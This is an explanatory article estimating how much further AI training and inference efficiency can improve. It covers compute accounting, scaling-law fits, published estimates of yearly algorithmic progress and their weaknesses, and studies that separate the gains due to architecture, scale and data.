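# How much efficiency headroom remains in AI algorithms and hardware

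## What counts as efficiency headroom?

Efficiency headroom in artificial intelligence is how much further the computation, energy or money needed for a given AI capability could fall. Developers can reduce these by improving learning algorithms, cleaning training data, keeping chips busier, storing numbers in fewer bits, skipping part of the calculation, or designing better chips. The gains come in different units and partly overlap, so adding up what remains requires a common unit and a rule for combining them, both of which exist but are cruder than they look.

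Most of the evidence concerns large language models. A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and uses the text so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token. Those probabilities depend on numbers called parameters, and large models have hundreds of billions of them. Training sets the parameters. In its first stage, pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text while an algorithm adjusts every parameter to make the token that actually came next more probable. Later stages, such as reinforcement learning, reward good answers. Inference is the use of the finished model, which produces its answer one token at a time.

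### Counting the arithmetic

The common unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication. (FLOP/s is a rate, the number of such operations per second.) Nearly all of a language model's work is matrix multiplication, in which each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. A token passing through the model therefore costs about 2 FLOP per parameter. Training costs three times that, because each forward pass needs a backward pass as well. The backward pass computes how the error would change with each parameter, at 2 FLOP, and how it would change with each intermediate value, at another 2. That gives two rules:

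training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

inference FLOP ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens generated

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) brought these counts into general use. The word "active" matters for a mixture of experts, a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. The *Estimation* page from Epoch AI, a research institute, documents how the institute fills its database of AI models. It applies the same restriction to training, counting only the experts in use.

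The rules work for ordinary pretraining but undercount the arithmetic for very long documents, because they leave out attention, the step that relates each token to the earlier ones. Attention takes more arithmetic per token as the text gets longer. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Google DeepMind engineers, puts the ratio of attention arithmetic to all other arithmetic at T/8D for a typical design, where T is the length of the text in tokens and D is the model's width (how many numbers represent each token inside it). With a width of about 8,000, attention takes as much arithmetic as everything else at around 64,000 tokens.

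Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, or 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total. Each token the model later generates takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so inference uses more total compute than training after 45 trillion generated tokens.

To convert this total into chip time, we need the chip's speed. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, is rated at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, but no training run reaches that speed. Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) is the share of the rated speed that goes into operations the model requires, and 40% is a reasonable round figure. EleutherAI, an open research group, equates the total, 6 × parameters × tokens, with the number of chips times their actual speed times the training time. Dividing the total by the actual speed per chip gives 9 × 10²⁴ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.25 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or about 6 million chip-hours,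 which is 26 days on 10,000 chips.

Outsiders use the same equation in reverse to estimate training compute. OpenAI disclosed that its image model iGPT-L took roughly 2,500 days to train on an older chip, the V100. Epoch AI multiplied that time by the chip's 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 30% to get 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Many published compute figures depend on a similar guess about utilisation, so errors of up to about threefold are normal even in the entries Epoch AI marks as confident.

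### Loss, and the floor beneath it

Efficiency means getting the same result with less compute, so measuring it requires a measure of the result. For a model that has only been pretrained, the usual measure is pretraining loss. This is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next, averaged over all positions in some held-out text. A loss of 1.92 corresponds to a typical probability of about 15% on the right token. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies should share loss as a common measure because most of a modern model's ability comes from training a good predictor or, equivalently, a good compressor of data.

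Loss falls with scale in a regular way. Kaplan and colleagues found that it follows a power law in parameters, data and compute, meaning that each tenfold increase multiplies the loss by the same fraction. They also noted that the curve has to flatten somewhere before zero. Text is not fully predictable, even for a perfect reader. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) therefore used a power law plus a constant and separated the irreducible loss (the constant) from the reducible loss above it. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted this version:

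L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and, from here on, D is the number of training tokens. The first term, E, is the minimum loss, which should correspond to the entropy of natural text, its inherent unpredictability. The second term is the extra loss from using a finite number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on a finite number of tokens.

The constants in that paper were wrong, as it turned out. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published figure, refitted the formula and got E = 1.82 where the original had 1.69. The original fitting procedure had stopped too early, which one of its lead authors confirmed. The corrected fit is

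L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

For the example model this gives a loss of 1.82 + 0.07 + 0.03 = 1.92, of which only about 0.10 is reducible. This estimate is uncertain because the example lies well outside the range of the experiments, which stopped at 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. The floor of 1.82 is also uncertain, since the correction moved it by 0.12, more than the example model's entire reducible loss. The constants, including the floor, also depend on the text and how it is split into tokens.

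If a developer divides compute well between model size and data, the formula reduces to L = L₀ + aC^(−b), where L₀ is the floor and the only variable is training compute, C. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) uses this form. With the corrected exponents, b is about 0.18, so ten times the compute removes about a third of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes about 50 times the compute.

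"Well" here means about 20 training tokens per parameter, and the example uses 150. For the same 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the corrected formula gives an optimum of about 300 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens, which would lower the loss by less than 0.01. But the larger model would need three times as much compute to generate each token. Developers who expect heavy use therefore have good reason to accept the slightly higher loss, because a training run that looks inefficient can still require less compute overall once use is included.

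### Effective compute

On a plot of capability against training compute, with compute on a logarithmic axis, a better method shifts the whole curve left because it reaches each level of capability with less compute. The size of the shift is the compute efficiency gain. If a new method needs a third of the compute, the gain is 3, and a run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP does what 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have done with the old method. The run's effective compute is then 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI, in a February 2026 guide to software progress (the combined gains from better algorithms and better data), defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. OpenAI, in a 2020 analysis, compared the idea to adjusting dollars for inflation, since a fixed amount of compute accomplished more in 2019 than in 2012.

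Small differences in loss correspond to large differences in effective compute. On the corrected fit, lowering the example model's loss by 0.01, about half a percent, is equivalent to using roughly 1.8 times the compute. This conversion depends on the loss floor, so uncertainty about the floor makes efficiency estimates uncertain too.

Using a single efficiency factor also means assuming that the old and new curves are parallel, which they often are not. The gain from a scale-dependent improvement grows with training compute, so one number describes it only at one scale. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, causes a different problem. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for 3% of the teacher's training compute. This shifts the curve to the left for anyone who already has the teacher, but it does not help a developer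 go beyond the best existing model. The 3% also excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

Estimates of headroom also depend on how progress is measured. Pretraining loss has become more useful as evidence since November 2026, when OpenAI published it for 13 of its base models. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed this series for the evaluation group METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. But loss doesn't capture gains made after pretraining, so an estimate of headroom based on loss alone would leave them out. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which have roughly equal pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

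### Arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth

So far we have treated all FLOPs as equal, but on a real chip the time a FLOP takes depends on how much data has to move to perform it. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* compares two times. The arithmetic time is the number of FLOPs divided by the chip's FLOP/s. The data movement time is the number of bytes divided by the memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can fetch data from its memory. Arithmetic and data movement can mostly happen at once, so the longer of the two times largely determines the total.

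Whether a job spends longer on arithmetic or on fetching data depends on how many FLOP it needs per byte fetched. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and fetch 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second, or roughly 300 FLOP per byte. A job that needs more than this keeps the arithmetic units busy, while one that needs fewer is memory-bound, meaning the arithmetic units sit idle while data arrives.

Generating text for one user is extremely memory-bound. Each 16-bit parameter takes up 2 bytes and is used in 2 FLOP per token, which is 1 FLOP per byte. For the 100-billion-parameter example, reading the parameters at the H100's bandwidth takes 60 milliseconds per token, while the arithmetic takes 0.2 milliseconds. (The model would need several chips, but splitting it across them divides both times by the same factor.) *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calculates that a similar case, with 140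 gigabytes of parameters on the older A100 chip, uses 0.6% of the arithmetic capacity.

The standard remedy is batching, in which the chip fetches each parameter once and applies it to tokens from many users. The FLOP per byte rises roughly in line with the number of tokens in the batch, so an H100 needs about 300 tokens at a time to approach its arithmetic limit. Training and prompt processing already handle many tokens together, so they can run close to that limit. Newer chips do not necessarily ease the problem for generation. From the A100 to the H100, arithmetic speed rose more than memory bandwidth, which raised the crossover from 156 to about 300 FLOP per byte. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this leaves a larger share of generation limited by bandwidth.

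### The product of factors

These pieces fit into one expression:

effective compute = money × rated FLOP per dollar × utilisation × software efficiency

Money times rated FLOP per dollar is the arithmetic a developer could buy if chips never waited. Utilisation cuts this down to the FLOP that go into the model, which is the training compute. Software efficiency is the compute efficiency gain over some reference method. With an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the example looks like this:

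| Factor | Value in the example | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $12.5 million | Larger budgets |
| Rated FLOP per dollar | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | Better or cheaper chips, lower precision |
| Utilisation | 0.4 | Less waiting for memory and networks |
| Software efficiency | 1 (the reference method) | Better algorithms and data, mixture of experts |
| Effective compute | 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | |

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) makes the case for multiplying efficiency gains. It describes the dollar cost of training as a combination of algorithms, chips, cloud prices and utilisation, and gives an example of how much counting FLOP alone can miss. Better algorithms cut the FLOP needed to reach one standard of image recognition about tenfold over four years. Entrants in a public contest with the same target cut the dollar cost 184-fold, from $2,323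 to $12.60, in under a year.

Multiplying the factors works only if they are independent, and they aren't entirely. Suppose a run spends 40% of its time on arithmetic and 60% waiting, with no overlap between them. Doubling the chip's arithmetic speed shortens the run from 100 units to 80. The run is then 1.25 times as fast, not twice as fast, and measured utilisation drops from 40% to 25%.

Using fewer bits per number (lower precision) mainly raises rated FLOP per dollar, because chips perform more low-precision operations per second. It also halves or quarters the bytes to move, which helps utilisation. Epoch AI does not adjust for precision when it counts FLOP, so a 4-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one. If lower precision makes the model worse, this counts as lower software efficiency.

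Sparsity, which means skipping some calculations, can raise efficiency in both software and hardware. A mixture of experts reaches a given loss with fewer FLOP, which counts as software efficiency. Some chips can also skip zeros in a fixed pattern, and manufacturers often include this speedup in the chip's rating. Nvidia's specification sheet lists the H100 at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s "with sparsity", twice its speed for ordinary calculations. An estimate of headroom based on that figure would include a doubling that most training runs don't get.

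The product describes training, so it mostly excludes inference savings. These savings lower the price of using a model, which can free chips and money for the next training run. They enter the product directly when training itself involves generating text, as in reinforcement learning, where the model has to write out its attempts before they are scored.

### Three kinds of ceiling

A factor's headroom depends on which upper limit one assumes, and estimates that seem contradictory often just assume different limits. The nearest limit is the demonstrated ceiling, the best that anyone has achieved, using methods most developers have not yet adopted. The engineering ceiling, which is higher, is the most that known designs and methods could deliver if fully developed. The highest is the fundamental ceiling, which physics, mathematics or information theory sets for any possible invention.

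The headroom in utilisation depends on the limit used to measure it. Large training runs typically reach 30 to 50% utilisation, so a developer at 40% could gain a factor of 1.25 by matching the upper end of normal practice. How To Scale Your Model reports that an H100 usually reaches only 80 to 85% of its rated peak, which puts the engineering ceiling at a factor of about 2. Utilisation cannot exceed 100%, so the absolute limit is a factor of 2.5.

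Each of the other factors has ceilings that are much further apart. For chips, the best-known physical limit is the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit at a given temperature. For software, the obvious candidate is the entropy floor E, which bounds how well any model can predict a given body of text but not how much compute a learner needs to get there. A method that reached a loss of 1.92 with a thousandth of today's compute would not violate it.

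A technique shown to improve efficiency counts as headroom only for developers who don't already use it. Leading companies keep many of their methods secret, so a technique that seems new in a published paper may already be part of their training runs.

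## How fast has training become more efficient?

Software efficiency has improved quickly, but nobody knows the rate well. The training compute needed to reach a given capability falls each year by a factor that central estimates put between about 3 and about 60. Over five years, a 3× yearly fall compounds to about 240×, and a 10× yearly fall to 100,000×.

Software efficiency is hard to estimate partly because researchers can't observe it directly. They measure capability and training compute, estimate how much of the capability gain came from extra compute, and attribute the rest to software progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure productivity, as a residual. Any error in the compute figures or in the assumed effect of compute therefore becomes an error in the estimate of software progress.

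### Fitting a statistical model

One approach is to write performance as a function of training inputs and release date, then fit the function to many models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, started from the loss formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. They supposed that parameters and training tokens each become more useful by a constant percentage every year:

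effective parameters = N × e^(g(Y − Y₀))

effective tokens = D × e^(h(Y − Y₀))

Y is the release date and Y₀ is a reference year. Replacing N and D with these effective quantities gives a formula with two unknown growth rates, g and h. The researchers chose g, h and the other constants to match the losses of real models as closely as possible. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate g + h.

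The data covered about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, tested on Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, an older standard collection of text. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months. This is equivalent to an efficiency gain of 2.7× a year, with a range of 1.8× to 5.3×. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives nearly the same range, 2× to 6×. The 2.7× estimate is best read as historical, since the data stop in 2023 and cover only pretraining. Even for that period, the interval looks too narrow. Epoch AI reports that a recalculation with updated data widened it to between 1.5× and 64×.

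A model's loss on Wikipedia text is a poor guide to whether it can fix software or answer graduate-level science questions. Benchmarks test such skills more directly, but most become too easy within a year or two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by combining 38 benchmarks into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. A model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, so researchers can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses the same approach.

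They then related capability, C, to training compute, F:

C = k ln F + b

Here k is the gain in capability from extra compute, and b is software quality. Estimating k requires models that share algorithms and data and differ mainly in size. The estimate used three such families, all from Meta (Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1), with four models each, and the average k was 0.168. Given k, each frontier model's b can be calculated from its compute and capability. Across frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Getting the same rise in capability from compute alone would have taken e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times as much compute each year.

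The result therefore depends on twelve models from one company. The Llama 2 family alone gives 4× a year and the Llama 3.1 family gives 20×, a difference the researchers could not explain. A lower k attributes less of the observed progress to compute and more to software. Estimating k from every model with a known compute figure gives only 2.7× a year. That is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better software, so this k includes some of the software's contribution. A regression that estimated the effects of compute and date together gave 20× a year, with an interval of 7× to 40×, but compute and date rose together, so the data can barely separate their effects.

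*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a different measure of capability, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes with 50% probability. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, 1% more training compute is associated with a horizon about 0.45% longer. Between 2019 and 2025, horizons doubled about every seven months, or 3.3× a year, which would have required effective compute to grow about 14× a year. Actual training compute grew roughly 4× a year, so software improvements account for the remaining factor of about 3.5× a year, with a 95% interval of 2× to 37×.

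### Following the cheapest model

The other approach needs fewer assumptions. The researcher fixes a capability level, lists the models that reach it in order of release, and keeps each one that used less training compute than every earlier model on the list. Fitting a straight line to the logarithm of their compute over time gives the yearly reduction. Ho and colleagues applied this method to ten overlapping bands of capability and got estimates from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×. They considered the method unreliable and put it in an appendix.

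The main analysis in Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how fast the training compute needed to reach a given capability level falls. Scher wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. The analysis combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with an average of ten benchmarks for models released from 2023 to 2025. The median across capability levels was 16× a year. An average using Scher's own subjective weights was 57×, rounded up to 60× in the title. Overall, Scher expected 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

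Some of the individual lines give absurdly high rates. At one capability level, the training compute required fell 30,000× a year, a rate based on six models released within seven months. Ho and colleagues give a more extreme example: OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If compute fell fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of 5¹², or 244 million, in a year.

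A comparison within one company is more believable. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B appeared 7.5 months after its Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute, a rate of improvement in training efficiency of roughly 40× a year. However, the newer model reasons at length before answering and costs more to run, which offsets some of the saving in training.

| Estimate | Models | Gain per year | Range |
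|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8×–5.3× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025: main method | 2023–2025 | 6× | 1×–50× across the three families |
| The same: regression on compute and date | 2023–2025 | 20× | 7×–40× (95%) |
| The same: cheapest model | 2023–2025 | 10× | 2×–400× across capability bands |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 2019–2025 | 3.5× | 2×–37× (95%) |
| MIRI: median | 2023–2025 | 16× | |
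| MIRI: weighted average | 2023–2025 | 57× | |

### Catching up and moving the frontier

Scher's figures measure catch-up efficiency, which is how much more efficiently developers can reproduce an existing capability. Frontier efficiency is how much software improvements help developers reach a capability that no model has had. Catching up is easier because followers know the goal is achievable, can copy whatever the leader has published, and can often train on the leading model's outputs.

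Catch-up is also the only one of the two that anyone can observe. Frontier efficiency depends on a counterfactual, such as how much compute 2023 methods would have needed to match the best model of 2025, and nobody ran that experiment. Researchers usually extrapolate from a family of smaller models instead, as with the Llama families above.

A catch-up estimate can be high simply because the first model to reach a level used more compute than it needed. One critic argued that two such models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, drove Scher's result. Many people believe their developers used enormous amounts of compute to make up for mediocre algorithms. If so, the next competent model would look like a breakthrough. When Scher removed both models, the weighted average fell from 57× to 44×, while the median stayed at 16×. The critic conceded that the original claim was wrong, but still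 thought the average had changed a lot for one or two data points.

The underlying worry does apply to Grok 3. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same capability level about a week later with far less estimated compute, a difference too large to come from a week of progress in the field. OpenAI's o1 would have reached that level before either, plausibly with less compute than Grok 3, but the analysis left it out because there was no good estimate of its compute.

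Catch-up and frontier progress can differ widely. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Over that period, the least compute a major developer used to reach a fixed, low score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell 50-fold. With small developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold. But the software progress shared by the whole field was only 7.5-fold, and most of the performance at the frontier came from larger training runs.

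The catch-up rate matters most to governments that want to restrict dangerous models. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of 3× to 60× a year for this rate and argues that dangerous models could eventually be trained on clusters too small for governments to monitor. The frontier rate, which is probably lower, matters more to a developer who wants to go beyond the best existing model on a fixed supply of chips.

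### Problems with the data

The leading companies rarely publish their training compute, so most of these analyses rely on outside estimates. Errors in these estimates especially distort the method that tracks which model used the least compute to reach each capability level. Underestimating a model's compute can create a false record and make progress look faster than it was. An overestimate usually has no effect unless the model was the first to reach its level. A couple of mistaken entries produced an estimate of about 200× a year in an early version of Scher's analysis.

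The 2024 study has a different weakness. It assumes all developers have equally good software at any given date. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that this can bias the estimate in either direction. If the developers with the best algorithms also collect the most data, the fit attributes some of the algorithms' benefit to the data and understates software progress. If better algorithms allow a developer to stay ahead with less data, the fit overstates it. In simulations with true progress of 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between data and hidden software quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5.

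The real correlation is unknown, but experiments that hold the algorithm fixed offer a clue. They give an exponent on data of about 0.37, while the 2024 fit gave about 0.04. Calculating the rate of progress involves dividing by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small would make the exponential rate nine times too high. Applied to the whole estimate, that correction would reduce 2.7× a year to about 1.1×. Whitfill offers the ninefold figure only as a first pass, since the studies differ in other ways, including the size of their models. Still, Anson Ho, a lead author of the 2024 study, has called the critique "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

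Mertens and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by estimating a separate efficiency level for each major developer. The most efficient developer got up to 61 times as much from its compute as small developers did. Efficiency also varied among models from the same developer, by a factor of 41 between the 90th and 10th percentiles. After allowing for differences between developers, the gain they shared was 7.5×, or roughly 3.5× a year. This estimate is also fragile, because in their regression on the 122 models from major developers alone, the shared gain drops to about 2.2× over the whole period, which is statistically indistinguishable from no gain.

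Benchmarks also distort the estimates. A saturated benchmark can't measure further improvement, so it helps to combine benchmarks into one scale. Developers may also train for particular tests, making newer models look better than they are. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing benchmarks that leading companies report with benchmarks that they don't. Models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the reported ones, a difference that equals less than three months of progress at the frontier and was not statistically significant. Training for tests probably inflates the estimates somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain most of the measured gain.

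Distillation also inflates these estimates, since the compute figures usually leave out the teacher model. For example, the 50-fold fall in the MMLU-Pro comparison ends with Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by pruning and distilling a larger model. Ho and colleagues excluded known distilled models from their main analysis, and adding them back changed the estimate only from 6× to 5×. That is mildly reassuring, but developers don't always disclose distillation, so the main analysis may have included some distilled models anyway.

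The largest gap in these studies is post-training. The 2024 study excluded it, and the later ones capture some of its benefits but have almost no public data on how much compute it used. Omitting that compute makes recent models look more efficient than they were, while omitting the benefits makes them look less efficient. A separate analysis listed by Epoch AI found that early reasoning models brought roughly a tenfold efficiency gain on some science and mathematics benchmarks. Anthropic has given an informal figure of 3× a year for post-training, without explaining it.

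### A best guess

In February 2026 Anson Ho reviewed this evidence for Epoch AI and guessed that training as a whole, including post-training, becomes 10× more efficient each year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. Ho called the evidence shoddy but thought it unlikely that several approaches would all point to rapid progress by coincidence. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used the same training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but does much better on a general knowledge test. Judging by how scores rise with compute among the GPT models, this simple comparison implies a lower rate of 2× to 5× a year.

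Several other figures cluster around 3× or 4×. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, lists three: the 2024 study's figure, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's guess of about 4×, and an estimate of 3× from *The Price of Progress* (2025). The first is based on pretraining loss, the second is one insider's impression, and the third measures the falling cost of running models, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

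*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) gives the most recent estimate, about 2.5× a year, with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×. It pools four earlier estimates and puts most weight on the efficiency of running models, so it does not directly contradict Ho's 10× for training. It adds no new measurements of training efficiency, and none of the estimates here includes models released in 2026.

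Frontier efficiency gains of roughly 3× to 6× a year fit the evidence best, and catch-up gains of 10× or more a year are plausible. Given Whitfill's critique, even 3× could be too high for the frontier.

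## Did the gains come from algorithms, data or scale?

If training becomes 10× more efficient every year, six years of software progress amount to a millionfold gain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that such a gain looks odd when comparing OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) with DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released almost six years later, at the end of 2024. Both models are Transformers, the design built around attention. DeepSeek-V3 adds a mixture of experts, a more efficient form of attention and a different way of encoding word order. These changes hardly look like enough for a millionfold gain. Even at 3× a year, they would have to account for a gain of about 700×.

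Either the estimated rates are wrong, or most of the gain came from something other than a stream of new algorithms. The two main candidates are better training data and a few algorithmic changes that help more as models grow.

### Swapping out the parts

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000× gain that the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues implies for 2012 to 2023 by measuring individual improvements. In ablation experiments, they replaced one component of a modern Transformer with its older counterpart, retrained the model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. The model had only 3.6 million parameters.

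Most components mattered little. A newer activation function, the non-linear step between matrix multiplications, gave an efficiency gain of 1.17×. Rotary encoding, which gives the model the order of the tokens, gave 1.44×. AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the update size for each parameter, gave 1.67× over a simpler method. The largest gain in this group, 1.87×, came from moving normalisation (a rescaling step that keeps values in a workable range) earlier in each layer. Different learning rate schedules changed efficiency by less than 5%.

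The combined gain is also smaller than the separate gains imply. When the researchers reverted four components at once, the individual results implied a loss of 3.55×, but the actual loss was 1.33×. Components from the same period probably work better together, so a single old component does more harm in a modern model than it did in its original setting. Multiplying the gains reported in separate papers will therefore tend to overestimate the total.

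The study also compared the modern Transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design before 2017. An LSTM reads text in order and carries a fixed-size memory from one token to the next. At this small scale, replacing an LSTM with a modern Transformer gave a 7.9× gain. Published estimates for changes the study did not test multiply this by 2 for mixture of experts, 3 for datasets and 1.6 for tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens. The total is about 76×, which falls short of 22,000× by a factor of 290.

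### Gains that grow with compute

To look for the missing factor, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million parameters, on the same web text. The two curves were not parallel. Reducible loss fell in proportion to C^(−0.067) for the LSTM and C^(−0.093) for the modern Transformer, where C is training compute. Setting the two losses equal shows how much compute an LSTM needs to match a Transformer trained with C:

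LSTM compute ∝ C^(0.093/0.067) = C^1.39

efficiency gain ∝ C^1.39 / C = C^0.39

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.5, even without further algorithmic changes, so the size of the improvement depends on scale. A Transformer with 2017-style components had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one, so the later refinements mostly shifted the curve a little rather than changing its slope.

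The other scale-dependent change was Chinchilla rebalancing. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers in 2020 to spend most of any extra compute on more parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2022 that parameters and training tokens should grow at similar rates. For a budget of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the older rule gives a model with about 6 trillion parameters and 250 billion training tokens, roughly 20 times the optimal number of parameters and a twentieth of the tokens. By the corrected loss formula, a developer who followed the older rule would need roughly 16 times as much compute to reach the same loss. At 10²⁰ FLOP the two rules perform about equally well, which helps explain why the mistake lasted two years.

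Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute the study assigns to 2023, the gains look like this:

| Change | Efficiency gain | Share of the total, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7× | 16% |
| Changes that do not depend on scale | 2.6× | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360× | 100% |

This works out at 2.1× a year and leaves a 6.5× gap to the target. The researchers suggest that data selection, tokenisers, many small innovations or errors in their exponents could explain the gap.

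Scale dependence also undermines the idea of a single rate of progress, because the measured rate depends on the baseline. In a series of ever larger Transformers, each with a mixture of experts, the efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year. If the mixture of experts gives a constant gain, the same models' advantage over ordinary Transformers of the same size stays at 2×. A developer who already trains Transformers therefore gets no further gain from the 63% annual growth.

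### Extrapolating over five orders of magnitude

The paper's first version shows how much the estimated gain depends on extrapolation. It reported a gain of 6.3× at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26× at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Compute rose by a factor of 30 between those points and the gain by a factor of 4.1, so the gain grew as compute to the power ln 4.1 / ln 30, or about 0.42. Extending that trend to 10²³ FLOP, a further 3.3-million-fold increase in compute, multiplies the gain by about 540, to roughly 14,000×. The first version's own total at about that scale, which also counted Chinchilla rebalancing, was over 20,000×.

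If the second measurement had been 20× instead of 26×, the same arithmetic would give about 3,300× at the frontier. If it had been 34×, the result would be 58,000×. A 30% error in one small experiment therefore changes the frontier estimate more than fourfold in either direction.

In a similar check on their revised results, Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% while keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. This moved the total from 3,360× to between 485× and 35,860×. Statistical error in the exponents is much smaller than 25%. The bigger concern is that the LSTMs might have performed better with better settings, because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and almost nobody has done the same for LSTMs. The study also used training passages of only 128 tokens, so it couldn't measure improvements that matter mainly for long documents.

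The treatment of mixture of experts probably errs in the other direction. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture of experts over an ordinary Transformer grows with compute, though their estimates differ widely, at 7× at 10²² FLOP in one and 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. A commenter on *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the research group's summary of its work on the forum LessWrong, used a third study to estimate an advantage of 3× for a model that uses 1/8 of its parameters per token and 6× for one that uses 1/32. These models also need three and six times as many tokens per active parameter, respectively, and comparisons that don't adjust for this understate the gain. If mixture of experts counts as a scale-dependent change, there are at least three such changes.

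A few changes account for most of the measured gain under every version of the extrapolation, so that finding seems solid. The total gain is uncertain by a factor of about ten in either direction.

### Crossing model recipes with datasets

The scaling experiments didn't test the effect of data, because every model in them learned from the same text. In *Pretraining Progress Is Mostly Coming from Data*, Patel and Han (2026) varied the data as well. They chose one public model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on combinations of the two at budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection filtered by a program that predicts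 which pages will improve a model.

Loss isn't comparable between models trained on different datasets, so the comparison used average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, moving from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 dataset gave a compute efficiency gain of 12.0×, or 1.51× a year. Moving from the 2019 model recipe to the 2025 recipe gave 3.7×, or 1.24× a year. Because these gains multiply, the fair way to divide them is on a log scale, where data contributed about two thirds of the total.

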